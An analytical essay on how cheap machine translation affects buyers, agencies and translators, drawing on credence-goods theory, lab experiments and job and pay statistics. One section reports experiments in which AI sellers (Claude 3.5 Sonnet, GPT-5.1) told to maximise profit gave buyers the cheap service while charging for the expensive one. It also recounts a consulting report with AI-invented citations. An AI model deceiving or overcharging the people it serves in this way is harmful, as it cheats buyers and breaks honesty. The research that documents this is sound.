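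The calculation also leaves out everyone except the firm and the seller. If machine errors cost Turkish bakers an average of £5 more per leaflet than human errors do, the machine's advantage disappears. Cao raises a longer-term harm as well. When skilled producers leave, fewer experienced people remain to judge quality, and the material for training future models gets worse. Cao accepts that displacement may be efficient for things that people simply consume, if the quality really is the same, and compares this to weaving, where machine-made cloth plays no part in designing the next loom. A warranty leaflet is much like cloth in this respect, but a translated medical textbook is less so. Cao doesn't estimate how large these harms are.

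Cheap AI output can benefit workers even when nobody can distinguish it from human work. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's model, early-career workers can buy AI output and submit it as their own without employers being able to tell. Sufficiently cheap AI leaves workers better off overall than they were without it if the output is worth something in itself. If it is worth nothing, as with a student's exam answers, workers lose in the main case the model covers.

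According to *Human-Provenance Verification*, cheap output puts the most pressure on human prices where the work is standardised, buyers accept "good enough" and someone can easily check quality. The pressure is weaker where errors have serious consequences or the expertise is hard to evaluate. The lemons model implies nearly the reverse, since easy checking protects skilled sellers from impostors. The two accounts describe different kinds of displacement. Buyers who can easily check quality may choose the machine because its work is good enough, while harmful displacement is more likely among buyers who can't.

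### A simulated market and two real ones

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, simulated how cheap AI output affects creative workers. Their market has 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers, and runs for 200 rounds. They set the cost of AI work at 5% of the human cost and capped its creative quality at 65% of the human level. Creators learn by trial and error whether to carry on, retrain, adopt AI or quit. Consumers differ in how much they care about quality, but all of them find searching the market more tiring as AI content accumulates.

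The theory behind the simulation predicts that sellers with low or middling skills will quit or start using AI, while the most skilled keep working for customers who will pay for quality. In the leaflet example, if a less skilled translator also costs £80 but her version is worth £100, she creates only £20 of value, against £45 for the machine. A product slightly better than the machine's does not earn enough extra to cover a person's time. In the simulation, the number of human creators fell to almost zero between rounds 40 and 60, then recovered to about 18% of its original level, or nine people. The survivors had moved away from technical skills and towards creative ones.

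Much of this follows from choices that Zhang and Zhang made. They used a search program to find settings under which some but not all of the humans survived, so the survival of a minority was built into the model. The survivors moved towards creative work because they set the AI models to improve about five times as fast at technical skills as at creative ones. The 65% cap also looks low for translation, because machines scored within a few points of human translators on most written text in the 2026 contest, although contest scores do not measure what a text is worth to a client.

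At least one of the paper's results must be wrong. It reports that the average price falls 72.3% from 2.32, but the AI price is 1.10, which is only 53% below the starting price. Weighting the prices by sales gives a fall of about 42%. In the same calculation, the share of consumers who buy from humans falls only from 14.4% to 12.8%, while another 35.4% buy from AI. Most of the AI's customers had therefore bought nothing before, which is hard to reconcile with a simulation in which four-fifths of creators disappear.

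The simulation also cannot test Akerlof's lemons theory, because its consumers can see quality and struggle instead with having too much to search through. When quality is visible, the best sellers keep their customers and those in the middle disappear, while in Akerlof's market the best sellers leave first.

A real market with visible quality gives better evidence. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large website that sells stock images, mostly to businesses and journalists. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images if they were labeled, but it still banned them in categories involving brand names, so the researchers could compare categories that allowed AI images with those that didn't. The site charges the same price for every image, and staff check each one for technical quality.

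The number of sellers active in a month rose by 88%, or about 940, while the number who did not use AI fell by about 23%. The number of images added each month rose by 78% and total sales by 39%, although sales of non-AI images fell substantially. The average quality of new images, which Goldberg and Lam estimated from predicted sales, rose by about 2%. Images by the remaining non-AI artists also improved, which suggests that the weaker artists were leaving. This is the opposite of adverse selection, but a sizeable share of human sellers still left.

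Goldberg and Lam think labels should ease worries about a "market for lemons", but the site they studied required a label on every AI image, so they could not see what would have happened without labels. Buyers there could also judge the pictures before choosing, unlike the firm in Leeds.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, a study of the Japanese art site Pixiv, found a similar decline where viewers could see the work for themselves. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who had not made AI their main tool posted significantly less, and their pictures received fewer bookmarks. Comic artists were less affected, because the pictures in a comic have to match closely in style.

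## When the seller also advises the buyer

Someone buying a stock photograph can usually tell which picture suits the article, but the firm in Leeds doesn't know how good its Turkish translation has to be. It asks the agency, which sells every level of quality it might recommend and earns a different amount from each. In Akerlof's model, sellers know more than the buyer about the car, but they don't advise him on how good a car he needs.

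### Three ways to serve a client badly

In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's 2006 model, a customer has either a minor problem or a major one and does not know which. The seller posts prices for a cheap service and an expensive one, and the customer decides whether to buy. The seller then examines the problem, supplies one of the services and sends a bill. The cheap service solves only the minor problem. The expensive one solves either, but gives a customer with a minor problem no extra benefit.

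In translation, a text has a minor need if a machine version is good enough for its purpose, as with the mixer's cleaning schedule, and a major need if it requires a skilled translator, as with the mixer's safety warnings.

The seller can fail the customer in three ways. The garage examples in the table come from *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020), a review of later research.

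| Failure | At a garage | At a translation agency |
|---|---|---|
| Undertreatment | The car needs a new cooler, but the mechanic replaces only a gasket | The agency runs the safety warnings through a machine |
| Overtreatment | A gasket would do, but the mechanic replaces the cooler | The agency hires a translator for the cleaning schedule |
| Overcharging | The mechanic replaces a gasket and bills for a cooler | The agency sends a machine version of the cleaning schedule and bills for a translator |

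Hidden substitution always overcharges the client, but it does not always produce a bad translation. If the machine translates the cleaning schedule well, the agency's lie only costs the firm money, but if the agency does the same with the safety warnings, the firm also gets a faulty translation.

### Prices that make honest advice pay

When a client can see which service it received, a condition economists call verifiability, the agency has to bill for what it delivered. But if the client cannot tell whether it needed that service, the agency's advice depends on its profit from each service.

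A machine-translated leaflet costs the agency £5 and a human-translated one £80, as in the earlier example. If the agency charges £40 and £100, it earns £35 on machine work and £20 on human work, so it recommends the machine whatever the text needs. If it charges £10 and £100, it earns £5 and £20, so it recommends a translator even for the cleaning schedule. At £25 and £100 it earns £20 either way and has no reason to mislead the buyer. Under this equal mark-up rule, the difference between the two prices should match the difference between the two costs, here £75.

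The agency might choose equal mark-ups even if no regulator required them, because clients who work out their gains will choose an agency that has them. Suppose that half of the firm's texts need a translator, and that a translation is worth £140 if it works and nothing if it fails. If the agency charges £40 for machine translation and £100 for a translator, a firm that understands the agency's incentives expects a machine version every time. That version works half the time, so it is worth £70 on average and the firm gains £30. If the machine price is £25 instead, the firm expects the right service every time and pays £62.50 on average, so it gains £77.50. Even an agency that sold only machine translation, at its cost of £5, would leave the firm with a gain of just £65.

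Few clients could do it, though, because they see prices but not costs. Ordinary pricing habits also break the rule. An agency that kept 38% of every bill, the average gross margin in the European survey, would charge about £8 for the machine leaflet and £129 for the human one. It would earn £3 on one and £49 on the other, which gives it a strong reason to recommend translators. But if a project manager can process twenty machine jobs in the time it takes to place one with a translator, the agency may prefer machine work despite the lower profit per job. The theory therefore doesn't predict that agencies in general will steer clients towards machine translation.

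Dulleck and Kerschbamer also assume that customers are alike and buy from whichever seller diagnoses their problem. Translation clients vary widely, and any of them can ask another agency to quote on the same file. The result is therefore less likely to hold in translation, though the other quote gives the client a cheap second opinion.

### Billing for a translator and delivering a machine

The firm in Leeds cannot normally see which service it received, so the agency can bill £100, deliver machine output and earn £95 instead of £20. Equal mark-ups don't help, because the agency never has to charge the lower price.

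Car owners sometimes ask the mechanic to put the old part in the trunk as proof that he replaced it. A translation client could similarly ask for the editing record that translation software keeps, or for a conversation with the translator. Either would be some evidence that a person did the work, but wouldn't show that the text had needed a human translator.

Under liability, the seller must answer for a service that fails to do its job. If the law enforced this perfectly, the agency could not send a machine version of the safety warnings. It could still use the machine for the cleaning schedule and bill £100, and it would have no reason to hire a translator for that text, since doing so would raise its costs but not the bill. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer explain that the two services then tend to end up with the same price. With half the texts needing a translator, the average cost is £42.50,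 so competing agencies could offer one price far below £100 for any translation that does its job.

The firm would no longer need to know whether a person or a machine had translated its leaflet, because the agency would have to judge that and pay for its own mistakes. Machines would still take work from translators, but only on texts that machines can handle.

Proving that a translation failed is harder. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note in their later experimental paper that strict liability works only if a court can establish the outcome, which often depends partly on the customer. If a baker injures his hand after skipping the warning page, the translator is not at fault, so the agency will want to know whether the baker read that page.

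### An experiment with 936 students

In theory, verifiability and liability should work equally well. In 2011 Dulleck and Kerschbamer, with Matthias Sutter, tested this on 936 students, who earned 14 euros each on average. Each group had four sellers and four buyers and played 16 rounds. Buyers had a major problem half the time and a minor one otherwise, and solving either was worth 10 points. The cheap service cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Sellers set their own prices, and anyone who didn't trade received 1.6 points.

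The researchers tested 16 versions of the market, covering every combination of four conditions. Under liability, a seller could not supply the cheap service for a major problem. Under verifiability, a seller had to charge the price of the service supplied. With reputation, buyers could recognise a seller who had served them before. With competition, they could choose among four sellers instead of meeting one at random.

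Without any of these, the theory predicted no trade. A selfish seller supplies the cheap service and charges the high price. The cheap service works half the time, so it is worth 5 points on average, and a buyer who gets 1.6 for staying out will pay at most 3. At that price the seller makes 1 point and would also rather stay out. In theory, either liability or verifiability would have fixed the market completely, while reputation alone would have changed nothing, because everyone knew when the game would end. Competition should have lowered prices and brought buyers in, but without liability or verifiability they would still have received the cheap service every time.

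The table shows efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved.

| Market | No rule | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One seller, no reputation | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| One seller, reputation | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Four sellers, no reputation | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Four sellers, reputation | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Liability worked in every kind of market. Verifiability had no effect when buyers met one seller at random. It helped more when sellers competed, but the market still lost more than half of the possible gains.

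Verifiability failed mainly because sellers chose equal mark-ups in only about 4% of cases. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which would have split the gains evenly between an honest seller and the buyer. But at those prices sellers made 4 points of profit on the cheap service and 2 on the expensive one, so they earned more by undertreating. They undertreated 60% of the buyers with major problems, compared with 53% when there was no rule. In both markets buyers earned about 1 point a round, less than the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out.

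Equal mark-ups did not guarantee honesty either. At prices of 4 and 8, a seller makes 2 points from either service, while a buyer with a minor problem gains 6 points from the cheap service and 2 from the expensive one. Sellers at these prices gave the expensive service to 38% of such buyers, which reduced the buyer's gain to the same 2 points the seller made. The researchers think these sellers disliked unequal outcomes.

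In the market with one seller and no rules, reputation raised the share of buyers who traded from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated them about as often as before, so more buyers were undertreated. The researchers suggest that recognising a seller can make customers too trusting. They also point to earlier experiments in which reputation worked much better because buyers always found out when a seller had cheated.

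Competition cut prices by about two points and increased trade, but it did not reduce undertreatment. When competition was combined with liability, buyers did very well, but sellers earned about 1.2 points a round, less than they would have made by staying out. A real agency in that position might leave the market or look for a way around its obligations.

The liability in the experiment was stronger than any legal liability, because the software did not let sellers undertreat buyers. Buyers also learned after each round whether the service had solved their problem, while translation clients often don't find out. The results show that guaranteeing adequate service repairs this kind of market, but they don't show that the right to sue a translation agency would do the same.

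### When the seller is an AI

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) ran a one-round version of the same market online, with about 300 human sellers and 300 human buyers. He then replaced the sellers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, and told it to earn as much as possible for its human owner. The buyers knew they were dealing with an AI.

Without any rules, 66% of buyers bought from human sellers and between 44% and 50% from the AI, depending on what data Erlei had given it. Efficiency was 61% with human sellers and about 37% with the AI. Erlei's efficiency measure includes what people earn by staying out, so his percentages are higher than those from 2011. Verifiability helped little. Under liability, about 78% of buyers bought whether the seller was human or AI, and efficiency was about 84% in both cases.

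The buyers were right to be cautious. The AI gave everyone the cheap service whenever the rules allowed it, while about 70% of the human sellers did not plan to cheat anyone. In one version, Erlei showed the AI records of earlier human markets. It then set prices of 4 and 8, which gave both services the same mark-up and so should reassure buyers. It attracted as many buyers as the human sellers did, but still gave all of them the cheap service. Equal mark-ups remove the reason to cheat, but they protect buyers only if the seller prefers honesty when cheating is no more profitable.

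Erlei also reports that AI sellers earned more than human ones, at the buyers' expense. That comparison is shaky, because the incomes he gives for the human markets add up to only about three-quarters of what his efficiency figures imply.

The AI's behaviour depended heavily on its instructions. In markets where Claude played both sides, Erlei told some sellers to maximise the combined earnings of seller and buyer, and these sellers chose the right service. Under liability they still overcharged 92% of the time. This was consistent with the instruction because overcharging moves money from buyer to seller without reducing their combined earnings.

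In a further experiment, human sellers could hand their decisions to the AI, and most did. When the AI always worked for the seller's profit, buyers could not see this, and there were no rules, sellers earned 1.9 points on average. Buyers earned 1.2, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. When sellers could pick the AI's goal, efficiency was 52% if the goal was hidden from buyers and 74% if buyers could see it. The share of buyers who chose a purely profit-seeking AI fell from 53% when the goal was hidden to 11% when it was visible.

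An agency could in principle compete in the same way, by publishing the instructions for the software that decides which texts go to a translator. But the buyers in Erlei's study knew that the stated goal was the real one. He warns that without enforcement, every seller would claim good intentions, so buyers would learn nothing from the claim.

### When the buyer is an AI too

A client that cannot judge an agency's advice might let software choose the agency. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, simulated such a market with copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, as both buyers and sellers. They ran 600 one-round markets and then some with 16 rounds.

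In the one-round markets without rules, the AI buyers did not buy unless Erlei and Meub had told the sellers to maximise joint earnings. Those sellers charged so little that they lost money. Under a liability rule, every buyer bought.

Under verifiability, sellers without any particular goal charged an average of 4 for the cheap service and 7 for the expensive one, making profits of 2 points and 1 point. A buyer should have expected to get the cheap service every time and gain about 1 point, less than the 1.6 for staying out, yet all the AI buyers bought. Sellers told to maximise their own profit charged 5 and 9, with equal mark-ups, and no AI buyer bought from them. Staying out was the right choice, because these sellers also planned to cheat, but the buyers seem to have made it because of the price. They did not work out the sellers' incentives from the price lists.

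Prices fell over 16 rounds, and almost every buyer in the unregulated markets was taking part by the fourth round. Sellers with no stated goal, or a selfish one, undertreated nearly every buyer with a major problem, and the buyers kept coming back because the service was cheap. Sellers instructed to care about fairness almost never undertreated anyone. Verifiability did not reliably help. Erlei and Meub did not run the longer markets with liability because liability had already solved the problem in one round.

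Erlei and Meub report higher efficiency for the AI markets than for the students in the 2011 study, for example 47% against 13% in the unregulated market with four sellers and no reputation. These numbers aren't comparable because the student sellers earned something for staying out and the AI sellers did not, so the same behaviour scores higher in the simulation. The 47% is also hard to reconcile with the fraud. If every buyer trades, half of them have major problems, and sellers undertreat all of those problems, efficiency on their own measure cannot exceed about 32%. Their evidence on who bought and who cheated is more useful.

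Both AI studies used older models, and newer ones may reason better about a seller's incentives. The result for AI buyers is still a warning for a firm that plans to let software collect quotes, because software that mainly compares prices will make the same mistake as a client who does.

### A report for the Australian government

Clients of real experts sometimes receive machine work without knowing it. One of the best-documented cases began in December 2024, when Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check whether the system behind a welfare compliance scheme worked as intended. The contract was worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025, and the department published it online that month.

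Accounting Times reports that Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, read the report and found more than a dozen made-up points attributed to his colleagues. He alerted the press. The report also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

The department's emails, which it later released, show that it heard about the problem from a journalist on 22 August. The journalist listed two books attributed to Lisa Burton Crawford, who had confirmed that she never wrote them. A third work appeared not to exist, and a fourth was a real article with the wrong title. The department gave Deloitte until the end of that day to respond.

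The employment department had agreed that Deloitte could use AI only to analyse computer code. Deloitte's staff had also used generative AI to summarise a court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte disclosed this on 2 September in a letter to Australia's Department of Finance, and acknowledged that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the employment department, replied that Deloitte had apologised for the mistakes but had never told her department that AI was the cause. She also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI.

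Rishniw asked for a refund of the final instalment, A$97,587.11. A department spokesperson later confirmed a refund of more than A$97,000, a little over a fifth of the contract. Deloitte sent a corrected report on 26 September and wrote that its findings and recommendations had not changed.

The case shows how little a client may see, though it is not a pure example of hidden substitution, since people evidently did much of the work and the client had approved some AI use. The department was a large and experienced buyer, the report was in its own language, and anyone could have looked up the references. Yet an outsider who happened to know the cited authors discovered the problem. If the same tools had produced a plausible but mistaken analysis with genuine references, Rudge might have found nothing to report.

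The refund was a limited form of liability, since it covered only part of the fee and came after public embarrassment. Deloitte's emails also carry a notice that a scheme under professional standards law limits its liability. A client who pays £100 to have a leaflet translated has no journalist asking questions on their behalf and would struggle to get even a partial refund.

### Honest agencies and suspicious clients

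Agencies might reasonably object that most of them give honest advice and the problem is getting clients to believe it, a complaint Palmer's agency managers would recognise.

The experiments partly support them. Even in the unregulated market in the 2011 experiment, 27% of sellers gave every buyer the right service in all 16 rounds, although cheating paid better. About 70% of Erlei's human sellers were honest. Real professionals do not always behave better than students, however. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe a field experiment in which one patient with healthy teeth visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended treatment. In a laboratory study, trained car mechanics were more likely than other participants to supply unnecessary services. In India, life insurance agents recommended a suitable product as little as 5% of the time. Similar undercover tests of translation agencies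 would be fairly easy to run, with one text that a machine translates well and one that it doesn't.

Suppose, pessimistically, that 30% of agencies recommend a translator whatever the text, while the rest tell the truth. The firm in Leeds doesn't know its agency's costs and cannot tell which kind it has. Half of its texts need a translator. Out of 100 texts, it will hear "you need a translator" for the 50 that do and for 15 that don't, so that recommendation is right 77% of the time.

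If the firm follows the advice, it pays £100 for a translation worth £140 and gains £40. If it buys the £25 machine version instead, it has only a 23% chance of getting an adequate translation and gains about £7 on average. With these figures, the firm should overrule the agency only if more than about 87% of agencies recommend a translator whether or not the job needs one. This assumes that an inadequate translation is worth nothing. If a clumsy version would still be of some use, the firm loses less by ignoring the advice.

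So a client that mistakes honest advice for a sales pitch can lose money even when nobody cheats, and the agency loses the order just as it would if the client had undervalued quality from the start.

Clients may also be too quick to trust an agency that recommends machine translation, because people expect sellers to push the more expensive option. At prices of £40 for the machine version and £100 for the human one, the agency earns more on the machine version, so the recommendation serves its own interest.

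An honest agency could make its advice more believable by showing the client what it pays the translator and what the machine costs, so the client can see that the agency earns the same either way. The client could also get advice from someone who isn't selling the translation, much as many countries separate doctors from pharmacies so that doctors don't profit from prescribing more. An independent linguist could read the mixer manual for a fixed fee and mark the pages that need a translator. The fee might exceed the price of translating a single leaflet, but a few hours of advice could easily pay for itself on a 20,000-word manual that the firm reissues every year.

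## What has happened to translators' jobs and income

Cheap machine output takes work from skilled translators whether buyers choose it by mistake or for good reasons. No source covers the whole trade, so it is hard to establish how much work they have lost. Many translators are freelancers, and the official wage surveys leave freelancers out. Professional associations do survey freelancers, but hear only from those who choose to answer.

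### Jobs in the United States

The most detailed official figures are American, but they combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language. Software that translates text threatens interpreters less. If interpreters made up half the combined group and their number held steady, a 20% fall in the total would mean a 40% fall among translators.

Employers reported 51,560 interpreter and translator jobs in May 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*. The bureau's broader estimate for that year, as Slator reported it, was about 78,300 jobs, including the 32% held by self-employed people. Without those roughly 25,000 self-employed people, the two figures are close.

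The broader estimate has held up fairly well. It was 68,200 jobs in 2016, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics then expected it to reach 80,300 by 2026, Slator reported at the time. By 2023 the occupation had gained 10,100 of the 12,100 jobs forecast for the decade. The bureau now projects growth of 2%, or 1,500 jobs, from 2025 to 2035, compared with the 18% it projected for 2016 to 2026.

Data USA's *Interpreters and translators*, a web page that republishes government statistics, shows almost no change in the number of people in these jobs, from 81,854 in 2018 to 82,682 in 2024. The margins of error for 2024, about 3,700 for men and 6,000 for women, are far larger than that difference, so the true number could have risen or fallen by several thousand.

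The Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation* (June 2026) describes a steeper decline. The number of interpreters and translators in the United States rose steeply until about 2010, when Google Translate became popular, and then grew very slowly. It has fallen markedly over the past five years, and as a share of all US employment it is now almost 20% below its peak.

The sources disagree partly because they measure different things. An occupation's share of employment falls whenever the rest of the workforce grows faster, even if nobody in the occupation loses a job. The newspaper's data also cover only employees. If an employer closes its language department and then sends a translator the same work as a freelancer, she drops out of the employee count but stays in the broader one. Neither count would show a change in her income, even if it had fallen sharply.

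### Pay

The Financial Times also found that, for the first time, translators' typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy. Slator reported that in 2024 the median translator or interpreter earned about 20% more than the median American worker. Both can be true because a few very high earners pull the average for all workers well above the median, so translators can earn more than the median but less than the average.

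Translators and interpreters have lost some of their pay lead over the median worker since 2016. That year their median pay was $46,120, about 25% more than the $37,040 median for all workers. Their median hourly wage rose about 4% from May 2023 to May 2024, from $27.45 to $28.58, and about 1% over the next year, to $28.93.

Pay varies widely around the median. In 2025 the lowest-paid tenth earned $37,070 or less and the best-paid tenth $103,660 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 27-3091.00*. Since 2023 the hourly wage has risen by about 7% at the 90th percentile and about 5% at the 10th.

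Median pay can also rise because low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose five translators earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, so the median is $50,000. If the two lowest-paid lose their jobs, the median rises to $60,000, though nobody has had a raise. Median pay among employees can therefore hold steady even when many translators lose their jobs. It also excludes the self-employed, who make up nearly a third of the occupation.

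### The jobs that never appeared

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, estimated how Google Translate affected translator employment by comparing 695 local labour markets in the United States. They measured interest in Google Translate in each area and followed translator employment after 2010, when Google released the service as a phone app. Translator employment did worse where interest was higher.

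A simple comparison of this kind can understate or overstate the losses. A city with growing foreign trade needs more translators and also uses more free software, which would hide the losses. If a city's companies closed their translation offices for other reasons and then turned to free software, the comparison would wrongly attribute those losses to the software.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes therefore used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use Google Translate but can affect translators' jobs in no other way. They estimated how much of the difference in use between places this factor predicts, then checked whether higher predicted use went with fewer translator jobs. Local trade booms and office closures should not bias the result, as long as the factor is unrelated to them. They also ran many placebo regressions, which repeat the calculation in cases where no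 effect should appear. These checks supported the original finding.

In an essay for the Convoco foundation, Frey estimates that there were about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023 than there would otherwise have been. These are mainly jobs that were never created, since the occupation was still growing for much of that time. The broader count was 78,300 jobs in 2023, so the loss made the occupation about a quarter smaller than it would have been.

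The size of the total loss is less certain than the finding that there was one. The study shows how much worse translators did in places that used the software heavily than in places that used it lightly. Turning that difference into a national figure requires an assumption about what would have happened if nobody had used the software. Written translation can also be done remotely. When a firm in Chicago starts using Google Translate, the translator who loses the order may live in Oregon, and the study would not connect her loss to the firm's choice. This probably makes the measured effect too small.

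The effect on wages seems to have been milder. According to a short summary, Mindplex's *AI Translation Revolution Crushes Language Jobs* (2025), translators' wages dipped after Google Translate appeared and later recovered as translators moved to more complex work. It also reports that a slight rise in Google Translate use lowered job growth by 0.71%. The Financial Times found that translators' pay relative to the national average peaked at about the time the app came out and then declined. Both findings can be true, since translators' wages can recover while growing more slowly than the average.

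Over roughly the same years, the industry's US revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, according to Frey, a rise of about 10% before adjusting for inflation. Agencies and software companies could earn more in total while the number of translators hardly grew.

Nearly all of this happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so the study mostly describes the effect of older, weaker software. It also found that in areas that used machine translation heavily, employers advertised fewer jobs outside translation that required Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese, although the declines were smaller in IT and engineering. This may matter as much for translation buyers, because a firm that stops hiring people who speak Turkish, for example, also loses the colleague who could have told it whether its Turkish manual was any good.

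### Online marketplaces

Freelance translators on online marketplaces lost work early. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* studied the effect of Google moving its translation service to neural networks in 2016 and 2017. Google upgraded some language pairs before others, so the researchers could compare changes in paid work for upgraded pairs with changes for pairs not yet upgraded. Routine translation jobs fell by 13–20%, according to a 2025 review of this research, *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence*.

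*AI and Jobs* (2023) measured ChatGPT's effect on another freelance platform by comparing translation and localisation freelancers with freelancers in construction design, whose work ChatGPT could not easily do. After ChatGPT launched, the translators took on fewer translation jobs, and their earnings from those jobs fell by 29.7% relative to the comparison group. Translation also became a smaller share of the work they accepted, so some of them probably made up part of the loss with other work.

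Both studies cover only work done through a platform, so a translator who moves her best client off the platform to avoid its commission appears in the data to have lost that client. The second study also depends on construction design being a fair comparison. If construction design had happened to boom in early 2023, translators' losses would look larger than they were.

The Financial Times cites a later and larger fall from the Oxford Internet Institute's Online Labour Index, in which the number of new translation projects on major marketplaces dropped by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT appeared. That figure has no comparison group, so it includes any general decline in online freelancing. It also counts projects rather than earnings. Translators' earnings on these sites may have fallen by less than half if the small jobs disappeared first, or by more if clients also paid less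 for the remaining jobs.

In June 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release, an article from Michigan Public (2024) reported that the "massacre of translator jobs has not arrived". That was a fair description for salaried staff, since official job counts had changed little, but it was already out of date for freelancers bidding for work on online marketplaces.

### Prices and workloads in Europe

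A freelancer's income depends on her rate and how much work she gets. If her rate falls by 10% and she gets 20% less work, her income drops by 28%. European surveys of freelancers cover both.

The 2024 European Language Industry Survey, which 919 freelancers answered, was the first in the series to find an overall decline in both activity and prices. Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, point out that prices fell despite inflation, so translators lost more in real terms than the drop in their rates suggests. By the following year, fewer than half of freelance translators thought their work was a viable long-term career, and among those with less than two years' experience the share had fallen from 69% to 41%. Only 57% said they earned enough from freelancing.

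In ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), language companies also expected both their own business and the industry's to shrink, for the first time since the survey began. Of the participating companies, 88% had revenue below €5 million. According to outside research cited in the report, large international agencies were suffering less, and companies focused on interpreting and audiovisual work were even thriving.

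Bowker and Rodrigues report that in the 2026 survey, translators again described a drop in work, though business in entertainment, arts and culture picked up. The survey also found a high average age in the workforce and signs that companies were reluctant to take interns. Its organisers did not yet have enough data to call that a trend.

These surveys are an imperfect record of prices because, as Girletti and Lefer note, they do not separate translation from revision and post-editing. For example, a translator might charge 10 cents a word for translation and 5 cents for post-editing. If she goes from only translating to post-editing half her words, she earns 25% less per word, although clients still pay the same rate for each service.

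Girletti and Lefer ran their own survey in Belgium and Switzerland, asking about the three services separately. They also found falling rates and lighter workloads, which freelancers attributed to AI, but professional satisfaction remained fairly high because people liked the work and the independence. Girletti and Lefer also cite a much more positive 2024 survey by the European Language Council, in which about 70% of 600 respondents said their rates had risen or held steady and only 35.5% reported less work. It covered the same year as the more negative 2024 industry survey, so results evidently depend heavily on who is surveyed.

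### Quebec and Britain

The Quebec survey, which Bowker and Rodrigues ran in November and December 2025, found that lost work was common and that some clients insisted on AI tools. Of the respondents, 44% had mixed feelings about AI in their profession, and slightly more were positive than negative.

English and French are among the languages that machines translate best, which may put extra pressure on Quebec's translators. Their largest employer, Canada's federal Translation Bureau, has also announced that it will cut its workforce by 25% by 2030. Employers rarely announce cuts to salaried translation jobs with a specific number and date.

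British translators were calmer, at least in 2024. The Institute of Translation and Interpreting, a professional association, published a survey of its members in January 2026. *Translator Work-Related Quality of Life report published* (Sakamoto, 2026) describes their working lives and job satisfaction as moderately good, and better on most measures than those of British university staff. They were less happy about their career prospects and their control over their work. Members who did more post-editing tended to feel their pay was less fair. In written comments, some said they were seriously thinking of leaving soon because AI had left them with too little work.

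Another British survey, of more than 300 translators, found that those who worked only for agencies were particularly dissatisfied with their incomes. Many respondents worried about whether they could make a living from translation in the long run. The researchers, Callum Walker, Joseph Lambert and JC Penet, presented the results to the same institute's members in 2024.

Three of the surveys asked translators about their future.

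| Survey | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Sakamoto | 2024 | 381 institute members | 66% expected to stay at least five years |
| Europe, ELIS Research | 2025 edition | 654 freelancers | 23% were considering leaving freelance work |
| Quebec, Bowker and Rodrigues | Late 2025 | 197 members of the professional association | 29.4% were thinking of leaving because of AI |

The surveys' questions differ too much to establish a trend, although the results look like a steady worsening. In France in 2022, before ChatGPT, only 9% of respondents to a similar survey were considering a career change. A British translator can expect to stay for five years and still think about leaving, and a European freelancer who gives up freelancing may take a salaried job as a translator. Also, people who think about leaving often stay.

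### Who answers the surveys

The Quebec survey went to all of the association's roughly 2,750 members. Up to 499 started it and 175 finished, about 6% of members. It took most people more than half an hour, so those who finished probably cared a lot about the subject. The 29.4% who were thinking of leaving amount to 58 people.

Anxious translators may be more likely than contented ones to complete a long questionnaire about AI, which would make the results too gloomy. Bowker and Rodrigues suspect a similar bias from independent translators, who are more exposed to AI and made up just over half of their respondents.

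Other biases make the results too optimistic. Translators who leave the profession usually leave its mailing lists too, so surveys miss the people who lost most. If 100 translators lose half their work and 40 of them find other jobs, a survey the next year can reach only the other 60. It will show a recovery if business for those 60 improves a little.

Few newcomers answered the Quebec survey, in which 79% of respondents had more than ten years' experience and only four people had two years or less. The British and Quebec surveys covered only members of associations, who tend to charge more or be more satisfied than non-members, according to Girletti and Lefer.

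ELIS has similar problems. Its 2025 report warns that the data are "not objective and verifiable" and reflect the mood of the market as well as reality. France, Italy and Hungary supplied 40% of the freelancers. The number of freelancers who took part fell from 919 in 2024 to 654 in 2025, and it is impossible to tell how much of the drop came from people leaving the trade and how much from survey fatigue. The 2026 respondents also chose themselves, since the questionnaire was open online to anyone in the industry, according to *Final week to contribute* (2025), a notice from the Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation.

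Official statistics avoid most of this self-selection but miss freelancers, who make up most of the survey respondents. Both kinds of evidence indicate that translation work has become scarcer or worse paid since about 2022, but they differ on how much.

### More translators and less output in China

The output of China's translation industry fell in 2025, yet the country had about 6.867 million translators, a number growing by 0.9% a year. These figures come from the 2026 report on the industry, which Peng Tianyang, head of the graduate school of translation at Beijing International Studies University, cited at a Beijing book fair in June 2026. Fan (2026) reports his remarks in the newspaper article *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?").

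That is nearly 90 times the American total, so the Chinese count must use a much broader definition, perhaps one that includes many people who translate as a small part of another job. Such people can stay in the count even as they lose their translation work. If output falls while the number of translators rises, the average translator produces less revenue.

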